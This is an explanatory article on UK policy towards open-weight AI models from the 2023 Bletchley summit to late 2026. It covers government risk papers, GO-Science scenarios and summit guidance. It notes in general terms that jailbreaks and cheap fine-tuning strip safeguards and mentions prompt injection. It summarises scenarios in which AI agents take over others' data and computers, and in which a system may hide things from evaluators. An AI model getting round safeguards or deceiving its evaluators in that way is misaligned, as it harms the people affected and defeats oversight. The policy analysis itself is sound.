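# UK policy on open-weight AI models, from the Bletchley summit to 2026

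## Open-weight models and the UK bodies that deal with them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through its own product or an API, an interface for sending requests to the model. Since 2023, British governments have dealt with open-weight models mainly by publishing papers on risk, asking developers for voluntary promises, testing models at a state institute and, later, supporting open-source developers. Parliament has passed no law aimed at such models. Three prime ministers have held office in that time and responsibility for AI has moved between departments, so statements of UK policy need a date and a named source.

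Much of this policy concerns "frontier AI". *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A few open-weight models come close to that standard, but most are far below it.

### What weights are and what people can do with them

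A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. The weights account for almost all of the difference between a good model and a useless one. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights to produce a likely next word, and then repeats the process for the word after that.

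Developers set the weights in two stages. During pre-training, the model predicts the next word across millions or billions of documents, at first at random, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. It can teach a model to do a specialised task or refuse harmful requests, and it can also undo those refusals.

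Pre-training costs far more than fine-tuning. In the 2023 discussion paper, UK government officials estimated that the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds in total to develop, and expected this to reach hundreds of millions or more. Pre-training takes up the vast majority of the computing. Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model in one field with a tiny fraction of that computing, so a wide range of people could afford it, "provided they have easy access to pre-trained models". Publishing the weights gives them that access without their having to pay for pre-training.

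People who use a closed model through an API have no access to its weights. Their requests go to the developer's computers, where the developer can record, filter or refuse them, or close the user's account. Some developers let API customers fine-tune a model, but the training happens on the developer's computers and under its conditions. People who run the weights on their own hardware are not subject to these controls. They can work offline, leave out any filter the developer recommends, fine-tune on whatever data they like and pass the altered model on to others. Most uses of this freedom are ordinary. For example, a hospital can keep patient records inside the building, and a researcher can rerun an experiment on exactly the same model years later.

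The same freedom weakens safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A filter on the developer's servers doesn't cover a copy running elsewhere, so only the refusals trained into the weights remain. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes two ways past those refusals. Users can jailbreak the model, which means getting round the refusals without retraining it, or fine-tune it on new data, which takes little money or effort. The study also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change.

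### Why publication cannot be undone

A model's weights are stored as files that are easy to copy. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once other people have copied the weights, their copies work as well as the original, even if the developer deletes the download page. If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous flaw, it can change the model for all users at once or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it, and the people it most needs to reach are the least likely to switch.

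A licence does not solve this. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues take this as evidence that technical access matters more than legal terms. Anonymous users and foreign armies have very little reason to respect a licence, unlike a company with a reputation and assets in Britain.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A harmless model is no worse for being permanent, and permanence is what attracts the hospital and the researcher. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They argued that this should not reassure us, because capabilities were rising quickly and a government that waits for clear evidence of harm will get it only after the weights are out. That is a good argument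 for testing before release, but it is too broad as an argument against open release in general, because open-weight models vary so much. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, some were about 400 times the size of others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a rule that treated all ten alike would be hard to defend.

### Open weights, open-source software and fully open models

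Open-source software comes with its source code, the text programmers write, and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A competent programmer can read the code and work out what it does, but nobody can do this with a list of weights. In this respect, published weights are more like a finished program than source code, although fine-tuning makes a model far easier to alter than most finished programs.

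A fully open model is one whose developer publishes the training data and training code along with the weights. Outsiders can then check what the model learned from and, if they have the money, retrain it from scratch, neither of which they can do with the weights alone. Many developers call a release "open source" even when they have published only the weights, so Özcan and colleagues prefer "open-weight". British official papers are also inconsistent, and often use "open source", "open access" or "open release" for the same thing.

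A government worried about misuse cares most about the weights, because they let people use a model immediately. Training data and code help people study a model or rebuild it at great expense. A transparency campaigner would rank the three differently, and some disagreements about "openness" stem from this difference in purpose.

### Who does what in the UK

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led AI policy from 2023 until July 2026. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it, and the Labour government enlarged it in 2024 by moving in several digital teams from the Cabinet Office, according to BCS, the professional body for IT. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. According to the government's 22 July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office,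 the department at the centre of government. Science and technology joined the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and online safety went to the culture department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology policy as "scattered". An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance oversees the Cabinet Office's part of technology policy and reports to the prime minister.

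The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the state's testing body for advanced models. It employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a 2026 written statement to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. It has no legal power over any developer. Its access to models before release depends on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the institute can download them without permission, like anyone else, but by then a bad result can no longer stop the release.

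The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has legal powers to enforce competition and consumer law. It can investigate and fine a model developer trading in the UK, as it could any other firm, or block a merger. These powers do not let it decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish. Similarly, the Information Commissioner's Office can act against a developer that misuses personal data, including in training, but it has no further authority over a model.

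The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises government and business on cyber security and helps respond to serious attacks. It is not a regulator either. Narayan gave it a role, alongside AISI and the culture department, in planning how government should respond to serious harm caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Such a plan covers the response after harm has occurred and places no duties on developers.

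Parliamentary committees can call witnesses, publish evidence and put public pressure on people, but they cannot give orders to developers or ministers. For example, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models for testing before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined large language models and, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, advised ministers to treat "open and closed arguments with care".

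*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gives the fullest official account of what is missing. The MPs wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. They counted ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to a model, the lack of power to restrict or halt its deployment, and insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release". A developer therefore risks a penalty for breaking competition or data-protection law in Britain, but no British law on frontier AI prevents it from publishing the weights of a dangerous model without first showing them to anyone.

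Geography would also limit new powers. The committee noted that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, open and closed, and described these firms as beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach". That is too strong for a company with British offices and customers, which regulators can fine wherever its headquarters are. It is much more accurate for a Chinese laboratory that uploads weights to a public website and sells nothing in Britain. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

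### The March 2023 white paper

The lack of an AI statute began as a deliberate choice. On 29 March 2023 Sunak's government presented to Parliament *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, which is a formal statement of what a government intends to do. It created no new regulator and proposed no new AI legislation. Ministers' reason was that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023).

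In place of a statute, the government set out five principles for the whole economy. Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* lists them:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision

Each existing regulator was to work out what the principles required in its own field and issue guidance, using the powers it already had. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) names the CMA, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Financial Conduct Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Health and Safety Executive among them. A central team in government would monitor how well this worked. The principles had no legal force, although ministers expected to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to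 them later.

Ministers argued that a single AI regulator would cause confusion and get in the way of existing regulators that already knew their sectors. The law firm Walker Morris (2023) reported that some of those regulators feared they lacked the statutory basis to apply the white paper's principles. A regulator can use its powers only for the purposes Parliament gave it, and principles in a white paper do not extend those powers.

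For many uses of open-weight models, the approach works well. If a lender downloads a model to sort loan applications, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises the lender and the Information Commissioner's Office supervises its handling of personal data, whether the weights came from California, Hangzhou or the lender's own staff. The approach is harder to apply to the developer who publishes the weights, who may have no business in Britain to regulate, and to the criminal who fine-tunes them at home. The police may catch the criminal, but he belongs to no regulated sector, so no regulator supervises him. With a closed model, there is a company between the model and the user that a regulator can contact.

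Labour kept the approach. On 20 May 2026 Narayan, then a junior minister, told the Commons that the government was "ensuring robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's record. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the Lords in October 2026, puts duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law.

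### Governments, ministers and documents, 2023 to 2026

Ministers' aims for AI changed somewhat between these dates. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, wrote to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about an AI plan to "accelerate growth" and enclosed the International AI Safety Report (Kyle, 2025). A year later his successor, Liz Kendall, called AI "the engine of economic power and of hard power" in a speech at Bloomberg (Kendall, 2026). Narayan had joined her department as a junior minister in September 2025. Burnham later made him the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times (*Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*).

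| Date | Prime minister | Minister responsible for AI | Document or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Michelle Donelan | White paper on AI regulation |
| November 2023 | Sunak | Donelan | Bletchley summit and its discussion paper on frontier AI; AI Safety Institute founded |
| July 2024 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Peter Kyle | Labour takes office and enlarges DSIT |
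| January 2025 | Starmer | Kyle | AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| February 2025 | Starmer | Kyle | Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 28 January 2026 | Starmer | Liz Kendall | Speech at Bloomberg on AI and national power |
| July 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Kanishka Narayan | Break-up of DSIT; AI strategy and AISI move to the Cabinet Office |
| 12 October 2026 | Burnham | Narayan | Written statement on AI policy |
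| 18 November 2026 | Burnham | Narayan | *Guardrails for growth*, by a Commons committee |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham | Narayan | AI Cabinet Committee; plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's 2027 G20 presidency |

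## What the government's 2023 risk papers said about open release

On 26 October 2023, the week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak's government published three papers on the risks of advanced AI. All three discuss open-weight models, but none recommends a limit on publishing weights.

The main risk paper was the UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI*. Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is a short threat assessment. It drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to that day's government press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. A companion paper for the summit covered developers' safety processes.

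The discussion paper and Annex A both state that they are not government policy, but Annex B has no such statement. The government's web page for the papers repeats the disclaimer for the discussion paper, but it is unclear whether this also covers the annexes. This makes little practical difference, because Annex B consists of forecasts and threat assessments and proposes no action. It is fair to cite Annex B as what officials believed in October 2023, but none of the three papers is a plan for open-weight models.

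### What the definition of "frontier AI" left out

The summit was about frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models of the time. The discussion paper's examples were the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, all of them closed. A diagram of the summit's scope excluded "sub-frontier foundation models" and low-risk narrow systems. This left out most of the models that people could download in 2023. Meta was a partial exception, because it published the weights of Llama 2 and GO-Science listed it among the few companies likely to build frontier models in the near future.

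The models that the definition covers also change over time, because a model can stop being "frontier" when somebody else releases a better one. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but an open-weight model that equalled it a few years later would be sub-frontier, even though it could help a fraudster just as much. The definition was a reasonable way to narrow the agenda of a short summit about new dangers, because new abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models. It is a poor way to keep track of open-weight models, because their risks come largely from remaining available.

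Annex B covered all generative AI, meaning any system that creates text, images or other content, and not only frontier models. Officials judged that digital risks were the most likely to materialise by 2025 and would have the most impact. Their examples included fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, none of which requires a frontier model.

Officials left powerful narrow systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, out of the discussion paper, although the summit itself was to cover narrow models with dangerous capabilities. They still mentioned in passing that biological design tools, which are narrow systems that help scientists design proteins and other biological agents, are often open source and therefore hard to safeguard. This is one of the paper's more worrying remarks about openness.

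### Open release against API access

The comparison of open release with API access takes up only a few paragraphs of the discussion paper, in a passage on tracking how people use frontier models. Officials wanted to be able to track use in order to monitor misuse, notice malfunctions and establish who is liable for harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Open release is permanent.
2. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safety features.
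3. People could use frontier models privately, especially open ones, and this would probably go undetected.
4. So people could misuse an open model without the developer being able to see or stop it.
5. However, open release is "essential for innovation" and for wider research into AI safety and beneficial uses of AI.
6. An API leaves the developer in control, but users can still extract some of the model's capabilities, and misuse may take less skill and money.

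Officials did not say which side of this outweighs the other. The steps also vary a good deal in how well they hold up.

Open release is permanent, but the loss of a closed model's weights can be too. Officials warned that frontier developers would need to invest much more in security to keep out the best-resourced attackers, and that thieves could use and modify a stolen model without detection. Release through an API is therefore reversible only as long as the weights stay secret. Theft still spreads a model far less widely than publication, which makes it available to everyone.

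The argument depends mostly on its second step, and the evidence for that step in 2023 was thin. Officials cited a Washington Post report about technology leaders calling for government action. They also cited a research paper on making harmful fine-tuning more expensive, but said it was too early to judge how promising that was. The claim has held up well, and Özcan and colleagues reached the same view in 2025. But closed models also had weak safeguards in 2023. Elsewhere in the discussion paper, officials noted that simple jailbreaks, such as telling the model to begin its answer with agreement, were often enough to get past them. Someone who could jailbreak a closed model had little need to retrain an open one. The important difference was that the closed model's developer could then fix the weakness or close the account. The gap between open and closed models should also grow as developers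 get better at protecting closed ones.

The third step holds for someone running a model at home. It is less convincing for large operations, which leave evidence elsewhere. If someone sends thousands of fraudulent emails, some recipients will complain, and the police can investigate without knowing which model wrote the emails. But they lose the developer's record of who asked for what, which is often the easiest way to find the culprit and decide who is liable.

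Officials gave no source for the claim that open release is "essential", and it is probably too strong. In the same passage, they noted that outside developers can also build applications through an API. Some safety research does need the weights, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. But a developer could give the weights privately to chosen researchers, and a footnote cited work on such intermediate forms of release. The developer would then decide who gets to look for faults in its product, which is a good reason to value open release even if some of the research could go ahead without it.

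Officials cited Alpaca to show the limits of APIs. Alpaca was an openly released model trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without GPT-3.5's safety features. OpenAI could close accounts, but it could not take back the answers or the model trained on them. Officials did not discuss how open-weight models make closed ones easier to copy, because this kind of copying requires a second model to train.

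The point about skill was true for beginners in 2023, who could open a chatbot in a browser much more easily than set up a large model on a computer. But once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result with a simple interface, everyone else can use it about as easily as a chatbot. This advantage of open release will therefore probably not last, and misuse through an API at least leaves a record.

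The comparison also lacks a baseline. In the section on biological and chemical weapons, officials noted that studies had not yet checked whether frontier models add anything to what people can find with a web search, and they judged the impact of current systems on these risks to be "still limited". The same question applies to open release. The argument shows that misuse of an open model would be hard to stop, but how much harm it would do also depends on what people could already do without the model.

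### More people to regulate, and more people looking for faults

In Annex A, GO-Science described open models as a "qualitatively different challenge" from closed ones. Giving many people access to a model raises the risk of malicious use. It also greatly increases the number of people and organisations that any regulation would have to cover, because anyone who downloads and alters an open model may have become a developer.

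But GO-Science also noted that open models let more developers look for biases, risks and faults, and that users can tailor them to their own needs. Closed models are "intrinsically less transparent", and their developers often publish test results that no outsider has reviewed.

The benefit of wider scrutiny was smaller in 2023 than this suggests. Three paragraphs later, GO-Science wrote that an average academic group could not afford the computing to train, fine-tune or even run open-source models, presumably meaning the larger ones. Many more people could download such a model than could examine it properly. The cost also limited misuse, since a petty criminal is unlikely to be able to afford more computing than a university department. As models get cheaper to run, both scrutiny and misuse should increase, though not necessarily at the same rate.

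GO-Science also had concerns about a closed market. A few closed models might offer fewer opportunities for misuse, but a fault in one of them, such as a hidden bias or a weakness to prompt injection, could spread to every product built on it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. This is an argument against relying on a small number of models, whether open or closed, because thousands of companies building on the same open-weight model would share its faults too.

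GO-Science's remaining worry was that the risks of concentration might be worse if the developers of a few closed models had "disproportionate influence over their regulation". Economists call this regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to bind them. GO-Science gave no example and hedged the point with "perhaps". Elsewhere in the annex, it warned that frontier companies need investors and users to believe in the power of their models, and that this very probably affects what industry figures say in public and in private. Officials relied on some of the same companies for evidence, so the warning also applied to their own work.

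### The forecast that open models would not catch up

GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts for Annex A between April and September 2023. The "balance of opinion" among them was that open-source models would not catch up with the frontier laboratories. They mainly argued that training a leading model was expensive and would become more so, and that universities, open-source communities and most start-ups could not pay for it.

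Annex A also gives the main reasons for doubt. Meta could afford to compete and was publishing increasingly capable models. A new training method or model design might deliver similar performance with much less computing power. Open models specialised for one application might also perform very well at it. GO-Science thought it almost certain that open models would keep improving, and warned that they would pose "different regulatory challenges" while behind the frontier.

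Annex B gives a separate forecast that is easier to check. Officials judged it "highly unlikely" (a 10–20% probability on their published scale) that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial frontier models by 2025. An open model that exactly equalled the best closed one would have contradicted the forecast by GO-Science's experts but not the one in Annex B.

The experts' reasoning did not explain why a rich company would not train a frontier model and then give it away. A lack of money stops a university from training one, but a rich company's decision depends on its commercial strategy, which can change quickly. Annex A's acknowledgements name seven people from Google DeepMind and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, all closed developers of frontier models, but nobody from Meta, the company whose plans mattered most to the question. This does not show that the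 forecast was biased, and anyone could check its reasons.

In January 2024, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* added a caution that open models such as Falcon and Mistral "cannot be discounted". GO-Science said an open model approaching GPT-4's ability would be a powerful tool for developers outside the big companies, but it still expected those companies to catch up quickly with any breakthrough from the open-source community.

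GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published two and a half years later, described a different market. It said that the Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a system in January 2025 that cost a fraction as much to train as its Western competitors' systems, and that China had since become the leader in open-weight models. Annex A had listed cheaper training among the ways the forecast might fail, but not a rich Chinese developer willing to publish its models. Whether open models have caught up depends on the measure and the date, and the AI Security Institute has since measured the lag directly.

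### Scenario 1: open-source agents and the crisis of the late 2020s

Annex A also contains five scenarios for 2030. GO-Science wrote them for officials to test policies against, and stressed that they were not predictions. In the first, "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source models cause a crisis.

For most of the decade, the big laboratories improve their models by using more computing and data, but a shortage of chips slows them down. Some well-known developers leave for the open-source community because they worry about how much power a few companies hold. The community works on systems that need less computing, and in the late 2020s it combines several AI systems with other software to make agents that can plan, learn new skills and work together with little supervision.

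In this GO-Science scenario, the developers release these agents with few safeguards. Within weeks, a small number of people are using them very effectively, for both good and harmful ends. Some users cause accidents, because an agent pursuing its goal may take over other people's data and computers. Others attack infrastructure and public services. By 2030, intelligence services are beginning to notice terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with these tools. Meanwhile, academics make a series of rapid scientific discoveries, and start-ups with skilled staff overtake established firms. GO-Science's first policy problem for this scenario is that governments struggle to hold open-source developers to account, particularly across borders.

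The scenario depends on people being able to download the underlying models. If the agents ran on closed models through an API, the companies behind those models could cut off the agents' access. The big laboratories respond quickly in the scenario, but this doesn't help much because the attackers keep their copies. The problem lasts, instead of ending after a few weeks, because open release is permanent, which is the first step in the discussion paper's argument.

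However, the breakthrough comes from combining models and tools rather than from training one enormous model. A rule that limited the release of only the largest models might therefore miss it. A rule broad enough to cover the components would also cover many harmless models, since nobody in the story knows in advance which combination will be dangerous. The scenario is more useful as an illustration of this difficulty than as evidence that open release leads to disaster. GO-Science deliberately left out any new government action and chose a story that ran against the balance of opinion among its experts.

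### Open models in the other four scenarios

GO-Science scored each scenario in its January 2024 report, which the government added to the 2023 papers as Annex C in April 2025. A higher score for access means a more open and decentralised market.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Position of open and smaller developers | Main problems by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | Open-source developers make the breakthrough | Cyber-attacks, accidents and attempts to make bioweapons |
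| AI disrupts the workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | Smaller developers lack computing and data | Unemployment, poverty and biased decisions |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | Open-source developers compete with big firms, start-ups and foreign states | Fraud, cloned voices and espionage |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | Open-source developers are far behind | A system too general to evaluate fully |
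| AI disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | Smaller developers begin to catch up | Disillusion, unequal benefits and some misuse |

In the "Wild West", the other open scenario, models are only moderately capable. The harm comes from their number and variety, and ordinary crime overwhelms the authorities. Some of the most advanced models come from authoritarian states. British use of these models grows because they do certain tasks better, but it stays low in some critical sectors. New digital industries replace some of the jobs lost to automation.

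Closed models do not guarantee a good outcome in the remaining scenarios. In "AI disrupts the workforce", tech giants keep tight control of systems that most operators consider technically safe, but the public turns against AI because people lose their jobs. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a big company sells access to a system that seems able to do almost any cognitive task, but keeps the weights secret. Evaluators cannot tell whether the system is hiding things from them, and some researchers fear a catastrophe. The danger of losing control of AI is most prominent in this scenario.

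Both open scenarios score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three closed ones score 4 or 5. This pattern should not be treated as a finding, because it depends on how the scenarios were selected. GO-Science started with 32 possible combinations of its five uncertainties, eliminated those that seemed implausible, and asked experts to vote on a shortlist of 13. None of the five final scenarios has open and safe models or closed and unsafe ones, so a department that tested a policy only against these five would not learn how it performed in either case.

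GO-Science's access scale put big technology companies, APIs, large investments and heavy computing use at one end, and start-ups, open-source models, local use, small investments and light computing use at the other. A company that spends heavily on training a model and then publishes the weights, as Meta was already roughly doing, fits neither end.

GO-Science's one conclusion about regulation was that, if highly capable open-source systems emerged, effective laws might have to cover "any potential developer or user", not just the original creators. This follows from anyone being able to alter the weights, but it would greatly extend regulation, and GO-Science did not explain how a government would enforce it. The possible safeguards it listed in Annex A included compulsory reporting of large training runs and compulsory safety assessments. These seem more practical for open-weight models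 because they could apply to a developer before it published the weights, though they would not apply in a country that declined to take part.

GO-Science asked whether the benefits of open release (faster innovation, wider scrutiny and a less concentrated market) justified the risk of letting anyone adapt a powerful model, but left the question for ministers to answer.

### The 2026 revision

GO-Science replaced the scenarios in June 2026, with help from the AI Security Institute and DSIT. The new report is also "not a statement of policy", but it devotes one scenario, "Open Frontier", to open-weight models. In that scenario, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Many organisations still adopt AI, a considerable number of workers lose their jobs, and the harm is difficult to contain with security measures.

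In GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, open-source developers cause the most trouble when they make a sudden leap in capability. The models in the later "Open Frontier" scenario are much less capable, and the trouble comes from how widely people use them. That scenario pairs open models with slower progress, which makes sense because followers can catch up more easily when the leaders slow down. GO-Science had already allowed for this in its 2023 scenario "AI disappoints".

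The new scenarios also no longer link closed models with safety. In "Take-Off", the most extreme scenario, a few developers control AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything, and security is poor because they are racing each other. "Slow Burn" combines strong security with a moderately distributed market. Departments can now at least test a policy against a scenario in which the dangerous models are closed.

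GO-Science expected a few large companies to dominate the frontier towards 2030, and many less advanced AI capabilities to become cheap and widely available. Most open-weight models belong to this less advanced group, which the Bletchley summit had put outside its scope.

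## What the Bletchley and Seoul summits asked of developers

GO-Science left the question of open release to ministers, but in practice companies decide it. On 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which advises companies on what a good safety policy might contain. Officials compiled it from what leading developers already did and from ideas that academics and civil society groups were considering.

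The guide is optional. Officials called it a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and wrote that the government was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". It covers nine areas, and many leading companies had already made promises on six of them that July. One of the other three, "responsible capability scaling", matters most for open-weight models because it is a procedure for deciding whether and how to release a model.

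### A procedure for deciding on release

The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The developer assesses a model's risks before training it and again before releasing it. It considers unlikely but severe harms, and also the model's benefits.
2. It sets risk thresholds in advance, specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.
3. It ties particular safeguards to each threshold and promises not to go ahead without them.
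4. Once the safeguards are in place, it assesses the risk that remains. It tells the government when a model crosses a threshold, and again before release.
5. It prepares to pause training, or to reduce access to a released model, in case a model crosses a threshold without the promised safeguards.

For example, a company might decide not to release any model that significantly increases the risk of cyber-attacks. It would then need to turn this into a test, such as whether the model can break into a certain kind of network unaided. Officials suggested setting the threshold below the level of ability that worries the company, so that a sudden jump doesn't take a model past that level. They also admitted that no fixed set of tests would catch every risk reliably, so companies should take account of expert forecasts and odd results too.

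Early in the guide, officials listed decisions that need care as models improve, including whether to offer a model through an API or open-source it. They then described stages of deployment, from small-scale internal use, through public release by API, to "irreversible deployment", such as open-sourcing. They advised developers to try small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones.

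This is probably the most useful advice in the guide for a developer of open-weight models, who could run a model behind an API for a few months, see what people do with it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. The trial would delay any release, and it would miss some dangers because ordinary API users cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals. Officials partly addressed this gap by suggesting that companies let outside evaluators fine-tune a model before release and test a version without safeguards, since users may be able to strip the safeguards from a model that has been open-sourced, leaked or stolen.

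Open release fits worst with the last step of the procedure. A developer can reduce access to a closed model, but if it has published the weights, it can only hold back the next model. Officials put their main warning about open-sourcing in this step. They said some models may pose extra risks when open even after the developer has tried to make them safe, for much the same reasons the discussion paper gave. They added that the benefits to researchers, including safety researchers, "may in some cases outweigh" these risks, but didn't say in which cases.

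They also recommended a new risk assessment whenever fine-tuning or access to new tools might make a model more dangerous. Outsiders fine-tune open-weight models, and the developer may never know, so nearly all of the procedure has to happen before publication.

### The chapter on misuse

Officials limited their chapter on preventing misuse to models behind an API, explaining that many of its methods "are unavailable" to companies that release open-source models. They did not discuss the six methods individually, but the effect of publishing a model's weights on each is fairly clear.

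| Practice | Model behind an API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor how people misuse the model | The developer has its own records | The developer relies on reports from outside |
| Filter requests and answers | The developer runs the filter | Users can leave the filter out |
| Train the model to refuse | Works until someone finds a jailbreak, which the developer can try to fix | Works until someone finds a jailbreak or retrains the model |
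| Check, limit or ban users | Possible | There are no accounts to close |
| Roll back or withdraw the model | Possible | Impossible once other people have copies |
| Review and improve safeguards | Improvements reach every user | Improvements reach only those who download the new version |

Officials thought developers of open models could still act against misuse, for example by trying to enforce their licences. The case of the Chinese military researchers suggests that this is a weak remedy against the misusers of most concern. Officials repeated GO-Science's point about the benefits of wider scrutiny, but applied it only to low-risk models.

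Limiting the chapter to APIs made sense for a guide to frontier companies, most of which sold access and kept their weights private, but it left developers of open-weight models with little they could use. The chapter on training data is more helpful to them. Officials suggested checking the data for material such as information about making weapons, and removing it where appropriate. This changes what the model learns, so a user cannot undo it by switching off a filter. Officials warned that a model might still infer the missing information.

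Reporting faults is also difficult for published models. Officials advised that disclosing a weakness to the public may not be justified if the developer cannot fix it. A jailbreak for a published model keeps working on every old copy, so publicizing it helps attackers indefinitely. But the businesses running those copies need to know about it, and the developer may not know who they are.

The government also asked several leading companies for their policies in the nine areas. Seven of these appear in the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies*, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the seven, only Meta regularly published the weights of its leading models. The list does not include the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of open-weight models. The outside contributors whom officials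 thanked were mainly universities, think tanks and AI safety groups, and none was mainly devoted to open-source software.

### The roundtables of 1 November 2023

The summit is best known for the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm and that its developers had a particular responsibility for safety. The declaration does not address open release, but participants discussed it in that day's roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) briefly summarises each of the eight roundtables, and officials had discussed each summary with the roundtable's chair. The UK published the summaries as host and stated that they were not UK policy. They don't record who made which point, so a sentence in them may reflect general agreement or one delegate's view.

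Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired Roundtable 2, on unpredictable advances in capability. According to its summary, open models help with transparency and research, but "it is impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released". This particularly worried the participants because such models could be misused, and they called for an open discussion to balance risks and benefits.

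The same summary contains a stronger argument than the one in the government's discussion paper. The participants expected AI's capabilities to keep surprising them, and thought the results of connecting models to other systems were hard to predict. If so, a model might pass every test before release and turn out to be dangerous afterwards, and the developer of an open model could then do nothing about it. This argument is persuasive for a frontier model, but less so for an open-weight model that is only as capable as a closed one millions of people have already used for a year, since most of the surprises should have come out by then.

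Roundtable 6, led by Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, was about what national governments should do. Its published agenda included "approaches to open-source AI models" and licensing, which here presumably means requiring developers to get official permission. The summary mentions neither topic, though it does say that regulation and innovation should go together and that product safety laws can encourage innovation. The organisers evidently thought both topics worth discussing, but the agenda is not evidence that anyone proposed licensing open models.

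Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired Roundtable 8, on what scientists should do. According to the summary, "we need to discuss open and closed release but not too heatedly", and a model's size matters in that discussion. The participants wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with AI vendors. They also wanted new kinds of model with "non-removable off switches". Such switches would be very hard to build into an open-weight model because the person running it controls both the computer and the weights.

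### Mozilla's letter and the case against it

That week Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter against treating openness mainly as a danger. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, three people from Mistral, and the French and Taiwanese digital ministers. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the Bletchley roundtable on AI's effects on society, also signed.

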